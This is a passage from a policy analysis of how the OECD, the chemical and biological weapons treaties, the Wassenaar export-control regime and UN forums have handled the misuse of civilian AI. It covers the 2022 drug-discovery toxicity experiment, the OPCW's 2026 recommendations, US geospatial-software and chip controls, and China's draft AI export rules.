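These limits are partly due to the legal competence of the bodies involved. UNESCO's members stated that their Recommendation covers ethical issues "to the extent that they are within UNESCO's mandate", with particular attention to education, science, culture and communication. The OECD's text came from its Committee on Digital Economy Policy. Neither body was well suited to negotiating over armed forces. But competence does not explain the neglect of misuse well, because UNESCO's constitution gives it an interest in peace and the G20's economic ministers had commented on terrorists online.

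The choice of ministries probably mattered more. In 2018 the OECD set up a group of more than 50 experts to work out what the principles should cover. The OECD's list of participants includes government delegates from departments for the economy, science, telecommunications, digital affairs and labour, but none from a defence ministry. The United States sent people from the State Department, the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation. Companies, trade unions and privacy campaigners also took part.

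Even so, at least one member knew the security argument well. Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, had co-written the 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, so it is unlikely that the experts had never heard the warning. But they met only four times, between September 2018 and February 2019, and had to agree on subjects ranging from the definition of AI to the future of work, which left less time for misuse.

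In July 2023, the OECD convened a group on the future of AI, with 54 experts from at least 21 countries, and listed defence among their fields (OECD, 2023). It did this without changing its founding treaty, so it could presumably have invited defence specialists in 2018 as well.

Governments also wanted texts that everybody could accept. Agence Europe's *G20 countries support digital framework focused on people* reported that the ministers in Tsukuba highlighted principles that had achieved "relative consensus". The United States and China were in a trade war, and a sentence about AI-assisted attacks by states would have been difficult to agree on. This is a plausible guess, because there is no public sign that any government proposed such a sentence and had to withdraw it. A sentence about criminals or terrorists should have been easier, since the same ministers agreed on such a sentence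 about the internet.

Boulanin and colleagues write that policy discussions divided along lines that reflect the "political limitations or priorities" of each institution. The Council of Europe did face a limitation, but only on defence. The evidence from all four bodies suggests that priorities better explain why they gave little attention to the misuse of civilian AI. Their members could have discussed it but spent their time on discrimination, privacy, jobs and economic growth, which were already causing disputes at home.

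### Whether general principles were enough

A defender of the 2019 texts could argue that they did not need to list particular attacks. The OECD wanted a standard "flexible enough to stand the test of time", and a list of dangers from 2019 would soon have looked dated. A developer that followed the OECD's principles would already have had to foresee misuse, manage risks at every stage and answer for the proper functioning of its systems, so it would have tested a chatbot for its usefulness to criminals before releasing it. In its 2024 review, the OECD concluded that the Recommendation was still fit for purpose overall.

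In 2020, G20 members and guest countries sent the OECD examples of policies that put the principles into practice. The OECD's report described numerous national strategies, research centres and ethics guidelines. It listed no specific initiative under the principle on robustness, security and safety, though it noted that some countries addressed the subject in broader strategies or through research. It also listed none under the principle on accountability. The survey had asked each government for no more than two examples of how it supported the five principles, so the lack of safety initiatives in the report doesn't prove that nobody was working on safety. It does show that no government put forward a policy mainly about safety as one of its best examples.

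By January 2024 the OECD's database held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. To illustrate the safety principle, the review cited Canadian and Mexican methods for assessing the government's own AI systems, Turkish and American work on data records, and laws on self-driving cars in six countries. These examples all deal with systems that might harm people in ordinary use, rather than with people who set out to attack others with AI. Some governments told the OECD that they struggled most to turn such broad principles into practical measures.

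The general principles therefore mentioned misuse, but they named no particular threat, set no level of danger at which a company should hold a product back, and made nobody responsible for checking. Governments applied them to problems they already recognised.

### What the OECD added in 2024

The OECD's members revised the Recommendation in May 2024. Under the revised text, developers and operators should have safeguards against risks from "uses outside of intended purpose, intentional misuse, or unintentional misuse". The members replaced "unreasonable safety risk" with "unreasonable safety and/or security risks". They also added language on disinformation and on the ability to override, repair or shut down a system that causes undue harm or behaves in undesired ways.

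In the review that led to these changes, the OECD said it made them because "malicious actors" might exploit AI for cyberattacks or disinformation. It linked the provision on shutting systems down to discussions about humans losing control of AI, a main topic at a summit in Britain in November 2023. The OECD had also sent governments a questionnaire that December. Most respondents ranked disinformation and threats to cyber security highest among the risks from advanced AI. The answers are weak evidence that governments in general had changed their minds, because the chart of risks is based on seven responses and 46 countries had adopted the principles by then.

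The revision is smaller than it may appear, because the 2019 text already mentioned foreseeable misuse. The main change is a separate requirement for safeguards against deliberate misuse, which the members placed under the principle on human rights and democratic values. They still did not mention weapons, military use or peace. The Recommendation remains voluntary, and it leaves each company to decide which kinds of misuse to prepare for.

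## A drug-discovery experiment and the chemical and biological weapons treaties

In 2021 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that designs medicines with AI, realised that it had never thought about misuse. It had been invited to speak at Spiez Convergence, a conference held in Switzerland every two years. The Swiss government set up the series to identify advances in biology and chemistry that could affect the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. The organisers wanted to hear how someone could misuse drug-discovery AI. The company had spent years predicting which substances are toxic, but only to keep them out of medicines and other products.

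Its scientists responded by testing whether their own drug-design software could propose poisons instead. In less than six hours, the software produced about 40,000 candidate molecules predicted to be highly toxic, including known chemical warfare agents and molecules that appeared to be new. Fabio Urbina, the study's lead author, says in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that it "just felt a little surreal" because the work was so similar to the company's everyday search for drugs.

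Urbina and three co-authors published the result in Nature Machine Intelligence in March 2022 as "Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery". The co-authors were Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive; Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London; and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute that organized the conference, who contributed in a personal capacity. The four showed the journal's reviewers the details of the method but withheld them from readers.

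### From a list to a weapon

The experiment produced a list of candidate molecules, not weapons. Nobody made the molecules, tested them or checked whether a chemist could make them, so the toxicity of the new ones is only a prediction. The known agents on the list suggest that the predictions were better than guesswork, but they are little evidence of how toxic any particular new molecule would be. Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022) therefore exaggerated when they wrote, in the Lawfare podcast *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*, that the model could design "thousands of new biochemical weapons in a matter of hours".

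An attacker would also need ingredients, equipment and the practical skill that chemists gain from years of dealing with failed reactions. These obstacles have held back illicit production in the past, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working group's report for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the chemical weapons treaty.

Weeks after the paper appeared, *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) called the idea of AI inventing chemical warfare agents an "unreasonable spectre", adding "as if we didn't already have enough of them". The aside raises a serious objection, because an attacker doesn't need a new molecule. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with a nerve agent that chemists had known since the 1930s. Although the cult employed trained chemists, it had trouble making and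 spreading the agent, and a longer list of candidate molecules would have solved neither problem.

Urbina and colleagues accepted part of this. They wrote that causing serious harm still took some knowledge of chemistry or toxicology, and that they did not want to be alarmist. But they argued that AI lowers the technical threshold, and that probably few of the hundreds of companies with similar software had considered its misuse. A government with a secret weapons programme would probably gain more from new molecules than a terrorist group would. It already has the chemists and factories, and inspectors might not recognise a substance that nobody had seen before.

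Some of the practical obstacles may also be shrinking. The OPCW's working group describes "cloud laboratories", where customers order experiments over the internet and robots carry them out, and cites a count of 15 organisations that offer them. It adds that AI is taking over parts of the planning that used to depend on experienced chemists. The group regards this as a trend to monitor, and most automated laboratories still belong to advanced research institutions.

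### The argument in IEEE Spectrum

Vincent Boulanin and Charles Ovink, who later wrote the SIPRI report with Jules Palayer, described the experiment at the start of *Civilian AI Is Already Being Misused by the Bad Guys*, an August 2022 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. They stressed how easily the researchers had adapted an ordinary tool, and warned that rogue states, armed groups, criminals or lone attackers could do the same. According to a summary on downes.ca, the site of the Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes, their main argument was that "responsible AI" initiatives had an "ethical blind spot" about peace and security, which developers should correct by adopting responsible innovation.

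Boulanin and Ovink made this argument three months before ChatGPT appeared, so the claim that people were overlooking the security risks of civilian AI is not just hindsight. Their article is not independent support for their own later report, but Urbina and colleagues had already observed that debate about AI's effects on society mostly concerned safety, privacy, discrimination and crime, and neglected national and international security. *AI Risks for International Peace and Security*, published by the Indian think tank ORF, shows that much responsible-AI work was under way by then, involving governments, professional bodies and civil society groups, and including a partnership built on the OECD's principles.

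This evidence concerns developers and ethicists, and governments may have known more. The researchers ran the experiment because a conference set up by a government asked the question in 2021, so at least one state was already looking for ways civilian AI might undermine the weapons treaties. The opening example in the IEEE Spectrum article also did not fully support its headline, since the researchers were trying to prevent misuse and harmed nobody.

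Urbina and colleagues suggested discussions at scientific conferences, a code of conduct for companies, controlled access to models, a hotline for reporting suspicious work and better ethics training for students. Like the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, their paper contained no proposal for states to negotiate anything. They may have seen no need for a new treaty, because two treaties already banned chemical and biological weapons.

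### A ban that depends on purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon by its intended use. Article II counts toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The types and quantities must also be consistent with those purposes, which include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. A disinfectant is therefore lawful for treating water, but is a chemical weapon if an air force drops it on a town to poison people.

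The convention's definition, which negotiators finished in 1992, covers all toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". If software proposes a molecule and somebody makes it to poison people, it is therefore a chemical weapon, even if no chemist had ever described it. The convention also lists some chemicals in schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check, but the ban applies to unlisted toxic chemicals too.

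Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. They must also make the same acts a crime for people and companies on their territory. A criminal who develops a nerve agent therefore breaks the law in any member state that has passed the required laws, whether the help came from a chatbot or a textbook.

Purpose also explains why the 2021 experiment was lawful. The researchers wanted to warn people and made no chemicals. The same file of candidates could be an early step in developing a weapon if its owner intended to make one.

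For the same reason, the convention places no duty on whoever builds or releases a model. A company that sells drug-discovery software has a permitted purpose, and the convention does not require it to test what else the software can do, check who its customers are or report suspicious requests. The ban on helping others would probably apply to a developer who knowingly helped someone make or use a chemical weapon, but it is hard to extend to one who publishes a general tool that a stranger later misuses. Companies' own tests for dangerous capabilities and the EU's AI Act now partly fill this gap, but neither comes from the convention.

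The convention places no duty on the makers of laboratory glassware either, and nobody considers that a gap. The omission may matter more for AI models because much of the convention's enforcement depends on physical objects. States declare factories and quantities, inspectors visit, and customs officers watch for certain chemicals. None of these checks would detect somebody downloading a model. The OPCW's working group warns that when AI design tools are combined with remote laboratories, monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment "may provide only a partial picture". The ban still applies in such a case, but the authorities are less likely to discover a violation.

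### The biological convention and its missing inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, uses the same approach. Article I bans biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", if their types and quantities have no peaceful or protective justification. The ban covers a pathogen designed with AI for use as a weapon as fully as one taken from nature. Each member must prohibit and prevent such weapons within its territory, but the convention has no provisions on the design tools or the people who release them.

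The two treaties differ mainly in enforcement. The OPCW has inspectors, a network of laboratories and a permanent scientific board, while the biological convention has no verification body. Its members spent years negotiating a protocol on inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the talks collapsed. Since then a support unit of a few people in Geneva has organised meetings and collected information that governments volunteer. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

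The argument that existing law already covers AI misuse therefore holds for both treaties, as far as the weapons themselves are concerned. It is more convincing for chemical weapons, because inspectors check compliance. The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors, so a government could obey every procedural rule and still conceal a programme, with or without AI. This gap is much older than current AI technology, so it would be misleading to count it as a failure to respond to AI.

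### What the chemical treaty's scientists discussed before 2023

Both treaties require their members to take account of new science when they review how the treaty is working. For chemical weapons, much of this work falls to the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, made up of 25 independent experts. The 2026 report describes what the Board did:

- In 2012 it noted that databases of chemicals were growing and that scientists were sharing more data worldwide.
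- In 2017 it held a workshop in Brazil on technologies that could help put the convention into practice, and participants discussed uses of AI.
- In April 2018 it devoted a whole section of its report for the Fourth Review Conference to big data, informatics and AI, and recommended that the Board and the OPCW's staff keep assessing them.
- In June 2022 it followed up that recommendation with a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry, including drug discovery and automation, where members considered risks as well as opportunities.

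The working group concludes from this that the Board has monitored AI for more than a decade. This overstates the record, because the 2012 observation it cites is about data, and the first clear discussion of AI dates from 2017. Even so, the record is stronger than anything in the autonomous weapons talks or the OECD's principles, because the Board held expert meetings on AI before ChatGPT appeared and made a recommendation about it. For chemical weapons, this weakens SIPRI's claim of a governance gap.

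The Board's advice on AI does not refute the claim, partly because much of the early interest was in AI as a tool for the OPCW. The Board's members also advise governments but do not represent them. At the review conference in November 2018, governments failed to agree on a final report, mainly because they were divided over chemical attacks in Syria and whether the OPCW should name those responsible. The conference produced no agreed response to the Board's advice on AI, which was a small matter next to that dispute.

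States seem to have done so little here because AI was one of many technologies on the Board's list, and no striking demonstration set it apart until March 2022. The division between civilian and military forums cannot explain their inaction, because the convention has always dealt with civilian technology and its inspectors regularly visit commercial chemical plants. No state held a veto either. If consensus fails, OPCW members can decide by a two-thirds vote, as they did in June 2018 when they gave the organisation the power to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria.

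Members of the biological convention had fewer ways to follow the subject. Any delegation could have raised AI at the expert meetings on scientific developments held between 2018 and 2021, but the convention had no permanent scientific board to pursue a topic from year to year. Delegates may still have considered AI, and the Spiez conferences covered biology as well as chemistry. At the Ninth Review Conference, which ended in December 2022, members created a working group to strengthen the convention. Its tasks included designing a mechanism to review new science, which would address one of the convention's oldest weaknesses and could also cover AI.

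### Sixteen recommendations and no mandate

In its next report, published in February 2023, the Scientific Advisory Board urged the OPCW to "closely monitor" AI-assisted chemistry and consider the opportunities as well as the risks. The Director-General replied that the spread of AI was particularly striking. But the Fifth Review Conference, held that May, also ended without an agreed final document.

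After that, most of the initiative came from the Director-General and the scientists. In April 2024 the Director-General invited ten outside experts to The Hague to explain what AI could do. Three months later he announced a temporary working group on AI, which the Board had recommended, according to an OPCW (2025) record of the Board's next session. In October 2024 Morocco and the OPCW held a conference in Rabat for 190 people representing 46 member states, including participants from governments, universities and the chemical industry. The conference is consistent with Boulanin and colleagues' account of expert talks with industry, but the scientists had begun their own discussions seven years earlier.

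The Rabat conference also stressed making the benefits of AI available to every region and helping developing countries use it to carry out the convention, according to an OPCW (2025) account of a later workshop in Shanghai. In the autonomous weapons talks, similar concerns had been a reason to leave civilian technology alone. At the OPCW they were on the same programme as the risks, which suggests that a forum can discuss both.

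In *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Weapons Regulation*, a statement to the convention's delegates on behalf of civil society, Roul and Kiyaei (2024) called for "proactive measures" against threats from AI.

The working group had 15 members from 14 countries and worked throughout 2025. The European Union and the United States helped pay for it, and China hosted one of its three main meetings. The members reached consensus on all 16 recommendations and published them in March 2026.

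Seven of the recommendations are about the OPCW's own use of AI, such as processing states' declarations, training inspectors and giving staff a secure chatbot. Four deal more directly with misuse. Under these, the OPCW would follow the development of automated laboratories, keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical production, with particular attention to tools that require no identity check, build ties with AI developers and scientific journals, and draw up a list of warning signs to help national authorities recognise misuse. The remaining five cover general monitoring, contacts with other organisations, anticipating new chemical threats and support for member states.

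The group also examined stricter safeguards. Sellers could verify their customers, screen out requests for prohibited chemicals and test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. The group says the OPCW can encourage companies to do these things but cannot require it, because it "does not have a mandate to provide governance for the misuse of AI". The group suggests that the OPCW could instead contribute to certification standards and take part in discussions elsewhere.

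The OPCW has acted on the risk, but only with advice, which its members have yet to turn into obligations. In its March 2026 *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the UK government welcomed the Board's recommendations on emerging technologies and linked the organisation's long-term viability to its ability to adapt. Members could give the OPCW a larger role by a two-thirds vote, but many of them would have to accept that a body of chemists and inspectors should have a say over software companies.

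Progress on the biological convention has been slower. In February 2024 IAP, a worldwide network of science academies, brought 38 experts from 32 countries to Trieste to test how a scientific advisory body for the convention might work, since governments had not yet created one. They used AI as the test topic and concluded that its implications for biology needed continuous review. In December 2024 the convention's members failed to reach consensus on a package that included a permanent mechanism for reviewing science.

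President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance. Such a system might help catch governments that violate the convention, but developers of biological design tools would still decide for themselves what to test and whom to supply.

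## Export controls on dual-use technology

Governments try to keep dangerous technology from foreign buyers by requiring companies to apply for export licences. States coordinate these controls for conventional arms and dual-use goods mainly through the Wassenaar Arrangement. On paper, its mandate suits civilian AI better than those of the autonomous weapons talks or the OECD, because its members discuss products with both civilian and military uses. If unsuitable mandates were the only cause of the governance gap, civilian AI should have come up there before 2023.

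### How a product gets onto the list

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Initial Elements* (1996) aims to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods by making transfers more transparent and responsible. The arrangement is not a treaty. Members take decisions on what the WTO calls "a politically binding basis", so no court can enforce them.

The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, lists 42 participating states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, including the United States, Russia, Ukraine, India and most EU countries, but not China. Members must run effective export controls and abide by the main agreements against the spread of weapons, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*.

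The members keep two lists, one for munitions and one for dual-use goods and technologies. A new entry goes through four stages:

1. A government proposes it, and specialists from the member states discuss it in working groups.
2. The members decide by consensus at a yearly plenary, usually in December.
3. Each government writes the new entry into its own law.
4. National officials decide on each application to export the product.

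Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* stresses the importance of the last two stages, because each state interprets the lists for itself and alone decides whether to allow an export. The same program might therefore need a licence in one member state but not in another.

The process is also slow. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) added the decisions of December 2021 to US rules in February 2023, 14 months later. ChatGPT was released in the meantime. The 2022 decisions took ten months.

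### Why AI models fit the lists badly

Export controls developed around objects such as machine tools, which a customs officer can inspect. The Wassenaar lists also cover software and technical know-how, and members have agreed on good practice for "intangible" transfers, in which nothing physical crosses a border. Emailing a listed program to a foreign customer can therefore count as an export, but no official sees it happen. Someone who obtains an AI model can also make as many copies as they like, unlike someone who smuggles a machine tool.

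Customers abroad often use a chatbot through a website, in which case the model stays on the company's computers and only its answers are sent abroad. The criminals who had Claude choose which data to steal didn't need a copy of the model, so requiring a licence to export it would not have stopped them. A licence requirement also would not stop an attacker in the developer's own country, because nothing would be exported.

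Published material is a further difficulty, because all the multilateral regimes exempt information that is already public, as the United States explained in the United Nations' *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2022), a collection of governments' views. They also exempt basic scientific research, because controls would needlessly hamper international scientific collaboration. A published paper on how to train a model is therefore exempt, and an open-source model that anyone may download and share most likely is too.

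This exemption is reasonable because licensing officers could not sensibly approve every physics article and can no longer control a file that anyone can download. For AI, however, it covers the models that are hardest to withdraw. A company might need a licence to sell a model to selected customers but not to give a similar model to everyone.

Even if members wanted to list a model, they would have to define it. They can often define hardware by a number, such as a chip's processing speed, but no comparable number tracks how dangerous a general-purpose model is. Size is easy to measure, but developers keep getting more ability out of smaller models, and the same model can write both a school essay and an extortion letter. Officials could instead describe what a program does, but a broad description would cover a great deal of harmless software, and a developer could avoid a narrow one by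 leaving out a feature.

The British government acknowledged in its contribution to the UN collection that a technology with both commercial and military uses is harder to identify as sensitive and then to control. It recommended faster and better-targeted listing.

### The American control on geospatial software

The United States took a narrow approach on 6 January 2020, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) began requiring a licence to export one kind of AI software to any destination except Canada. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, acted under a 2018 law that requires controls on emerging technologies. Its stated grounds were that the software might provide a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justified control.

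The software trains a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to recognise objects in images taken from above. It also works on point clouds, which are sets of measured points that describe a surface in three dimensions. An aid agency could use such a tool to count damaged houses after an earthquake, and an army could use it to find enemy vehicles. The control applied only if the software did all of the following:

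- It gave users a graphical interface in which to mark objects, such as vehicles or houses, as examples.
- It adjusted the examples for scale, colour and rotation.
- It trained the network to detect the object from those examples.
- It used the trained network to find the object in other images.

A program without a graphical interface did not meet the definition, even if it was useful to an army. The definition could still cover ordinary commercial products. The lawyers Braverman and Wong (2020), in *U.S. Adopts Strict Controls for Export of Certain Geo-Spatial Imagery Software Technology*, warned that it included some software for self-driving vehicles.

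Washington did seek a multilateral version of the control. It had placed the software in a temporary category that lasts one year, which the bureau can extend twice if the government has proposed the control to the relevant international regime. The government sent its proposal to Wassenaar within the first year. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), Wassenaar did not formally convene in 2020 because of the pandemic, and its limited deliberations in 2021 left too little time to discuss the proposal. The bureau extended the control twice, and Export Compliance Daily (2022) reported that the bureau would try again at the 2022 plenary.

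The attempt appears to have failed. In June 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's list of temporarily controlled items, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, still gave 6 January 2023 as the software's removal date and recorded no later amendment. Unless the bureau moved the software to a permanent entry, it has since been in the residual class of goods that no control list names, which exporters can usually sell without a licence.

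Members keep their deliberations confidential, so it is not publicly known whether any state objected. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a fellow member, ten months before the 2022 plenary probably made consensus harder, but members still agreed on other changes that year. They may simply have thought that the definition was poor, or that it was not worth controlling software that competitors outside the regime could write.

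This is nevertheless the clearest case so far of a government bringing civilian AI software to a security forum before 2023. Unlike in the autonomous weapons talks, the forum's mandate covered the subject and one state wanted action. Members discussed the proposal little and apparently took no action on it. The concern behind it was also narrow, as the United States wanted to deny other governments a military or intelligence advantage. Even if every member had accepted the proposal, it would not have covered a criminal using a chatbot.

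### Chips, and acting without the regime

On 7 October 2022 the United States unilaterally restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips, equipment for making them and items for supercomputers, without waiting for the Wassenaar Arrangement to act. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) extended the same controls to Macau in January 2023.

Chips suit export controls much better than models do. They are physical objects, officials can define them by performance, and few companies can make the most advanced ones. Developers also need them in large numbers to train the strongest models. The United States could try to slow Chinese AI development by controlling chips, without defining what makes a model dangerous.

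By acting alone, Washington also avoided the consensus rule, under which Russia could have blocked the measure. But a national control does not bind foreign suppliers. Four years later, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the chip controls had helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, but that Chinese rivals were finding workarounds.

The chip controls show that by October 2022 at least one government considered the hardware behind civilian AI important enough to security to restrict a large trade. This makes it harder to argue that governments saw no connection between civilian AI and security before ChatGPT. But no multilateral forum adopted the controls, so they are not evidence that one dealt with the risks of civilian AI, and they did nothing about the misuse of existing models. The US government was concerned with a structural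 matter, competition with a rival state, and had little reason to take it to a forum where the rival's partners had a veto.

### Commercial drones in Ukraine

Civilian drones have themselves been used on the battlefield. Models made for farming or photography increasingly include software that lets them navigate on their own and follow people or vehicles. Boulanin and colleagues describe how quickly armies and armed groups have used these features for military purposes, even when the manufacturer objects.

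On 11 November 2022 DJI, the Chinese company that leads the commercial drone market, said publicly that it had always opposed the use of civilian drones in combat. It also denied being a "Chinese military company". The US Defense Department had given it that label a month earlier, so DJI had a commercial reason to distance itself from war as well as any moral one. The statement had little visible effect. Boulanin and colleagues report that armies have used DJI's drones on a massive scale in Ukraine.

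A manufacturer has little control over a drone once a shop has sold it. Soldiers, volunteers and traders can buy drones in a third country and carry them to the front without DJI's consent. Export controls face the same difficulty, because officials can examine an order for one radar system but can hardly examine every sale of a product that hobbyists buy in large numbers. A Wassenaar listing also would not have bound China, where DJI is based, because China is not a member.

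It is less certain how much of this problem comes from AI. A cheap flying camera would be valuable to an infantry unit even if a soldier had to steer it the whole time, and armies would probably have bought such drones without tracking software. The software makes them easier to fly and better at following a target. The case is therefore better evidence that a company's stated opposition cannot keep a civilian product out of a war than that AI made the product dangerous.

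### The dispute over peaceful uses

In 2021 China complained to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security, that export controls were too strict. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) listed 27 sponsors of its draft resolution, including China and Russia. The committee adopted the text on 3 November, and the General Assembly adopted it on 24 December as resolution 76/234. The Assembly vote was 78 in favour and 53 against, with 32 abstentions, so only about four in ten UN members supported it.

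In its 2021 resolution *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, the UN General Assembly noted "with concern" that undue restrictions on exports to developing countries persisted. It urged states not to maintain restrictions incompatible with their obligations and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The resolution refers to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons but not to AI.

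AI did come up when governments sent in those views in 2022. China argued that every country has a right to use science for peaceful purposes, and that some states were using security as a pretext to deny developing countries that right for geopolitical reasons. It named AI first in a list of fields where it said these states were restricting or blocking normal technology transfers. It also accused them of trying to turn the existing regimes into a new COCOM, the committee through which Western countries limited trade with the communist bloc during the Cold War.

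China objected to a closed group of suppliers deciding what everybody else could buy, not to export controls themselves. It wrote that it valued the regimes' control lists and drew on them, and that it was willing to develop relations with Wassenaar. It wanted exporters, importers and users to negotiate the rules together, possibly in a new regime under the General Assembly that would discuss control lists for all countries.

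Australia voted against the resolution and rejected its premise, saying there was no evidence that co-operation in the regimes had ever led a state to refuse an export for peaceful purposes. It said national authorities refused exports only when they saw an unacceptable risk that the buyer would divert the goods to a weapons programme. Australia also warned that the resolution could lead to more refusals. If regime members had to open their discussions to every state, including those seeking weapons, they would share less intelligence, and less-informed licensing officers would refuse more exports.

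The United States went further and said that China wanted to address "a problem that does not exist". It wrote that controls applied to 1 per cent or less of world trade and that officials had refused only a single-digit percentage of licence applications over the decades. It argued that controls expand access to technology because buyers and sellers trade sensitive goods more readily when they trust the safeguards.

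These figures are only a partial answer to China's complaint. The low refusal rate excludes companies that never apply because they expect a refusal, and a small share of world trade can include the components an industry most needs. Just over four months after the American reply, the United States introduced the chip controls, which made it harder to argue that export controls did not hinder civilian development. But China had an obvious interest in describing its own access to advanced chips as a concern of poor countries. Its proposal for universal negotiations would also have given a say to governments the controls were meant to restrain.

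The United States also mentioned AI, as a technology that governments might use to watch their populations. Civilian AI was thus part of a debate on international security before 2023, but the two powers' main examples were that states might withhold it from one another or use it for repression. That debate gave developing countries a reason to distrust any proposal to control civilian AI, much as the wish to protect peaceful uses had done in the autonomous weapons talks. In December 2022 the Assembly adopted a follow-up resolution with the same title, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2022).

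### China's own draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the national list of banned and restricted exports. It would ban exports of large models trained on what the government classes as core data, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Models of any size trained on "important data" would need permission. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or key information infrastructure.

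The ministries look at a model's training data and users, which avoids part of the problem of measuring its abilities. But a model trained entirely on public data can still help a hacker. The commerce ministry did cite misuse as one of its reasons, and referred to systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own.

The draft controls would exempt technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or academic papers, AsiaOne reports. New open-source exports of listed technology would go through simplified licensing. The draft also does not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

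China has a commercial reason for this leniency, because its developers have won users abroad with cheap, capable models. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies while the ministries prepare the final rules. Within a week of the announcement, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV reported that two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered and obtained the right to release open-source models and license their technology overseas. Under the draft, someone abroad who wanted to misuse a Chinese model could still download one that was already public or use a newer one in a browser.

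## The UN's reports on new technology and its talks on cyber security

The First Committee, where China complained about export controls in 2021, can discuss anything that bears on disarmament or international security. Every UN member has a seat there and none has a veto. Before 2023, two lines of work under the committee came close to covering civilian AI: a yearly report on new technology, and talks on the security of computers and networks. They are the strongest evidence that multilateral forums did not entirely neglect the risks of civilian AI.

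### India's resolution and the yearly reports

Science and technology have been on the committee's agenda since 1988, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. In 1990, after a report from the Secretary-General, the General Assembly agreed that countries should position themselves better to follow technological change. It adopted no resolution on the subject from 2006 until 2017, when India led a new one. The Assembly passed it without a vote and asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to report on current developments and their possible impact on security and disarmament.

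Guterres reported every year from 2018 to 2022. India kept reintroducing the resolution. A United Nations record of the 2018 session shows that the committee had his first report when it considered that year's text. In its *Statement by India during the thematic debate on Other Disarmament Measures* (2020), the Permanent Mission of India to the UN noted with pleasure that the committee had adopted the resolution by consensus three years in a row.

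States agreed on the resolution easily, partly because they could do everything it asked without changing any rules for their companies. The United Nations draft, *Role of science and technology in the context of international security* (2022), had sponsors ranging from Germany and Australia to Kazakhstan and Nicaragua. It recognised that new technology can have both civilian and military applications, which is "dual-use" in the narrow sense. It asked governments to watch for developments that could endanger international security and to consult experts from industry, research and civil society.

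The reports were meant to cover AI from the start. Guterres announced the first one in the year of his disarmament agenda, in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the work of the Organization*, and named the challenges as "autonomous weapons, artificial intelligence and cyberthreats". He thus listed AI separately from autonomous weapons, unlike the diplomats in Geneva.

But the reports had a military scope. UNODA's *Report of the Secretary-General on current developments in science and technology* describes the 2020 edition as an overview of developments "relevant to the means and methods of warfare", a phrase from humanitarian law for weapons and the ways armies use them. That scope covers civilian AI mainly as a source of military technology and excludes its use by ordinary criminals. The 2020 edition also examined broader impacts on security, so its drafters had room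 to raise such misuse, but they approached the subject in terms of weapons.

In that edition (United Nations, 2020), Guterres warned of growing concerns that technology was "outpacing the capacity of normative and governance frameworks" to understand and manage the risks. The head of the UN was making a claim close to the one SIPRI made five years later about a governance gap. It is hard to argue that governments had not been warned, but they responded mainly by asking for another report.

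In *Action 27(e)* of the United Nations' Pact for the Future, a 2024 agreement, world leaders asked for the series of reports to continue. Its scope has hardly changed. The 2024 and 2025 editions of the United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* both cover developments relevant to "weapons, means or methods of warfare".

India's resolution therefore let states discuss AI and security every year in a forum where nobody could block them. No rule excluded the misuse of civilian AI from the discussion. The Assembly could have widened the scope of the reports by changing a line in its request, but there is little sign that any government tried.

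### Two cyber reports that do not name AI

The UN has discussed digital security since 1998. Small groups of government experts did most of the early work, and in 2015 one of them agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave. In 2018 the General Assembly set up two processes because Russia and the United States each sponsored their own. The American proposal created another Group of Governmental Experts, with members from 25 states, while the Russian one created an Open-ended Working Group that any UN member could join.

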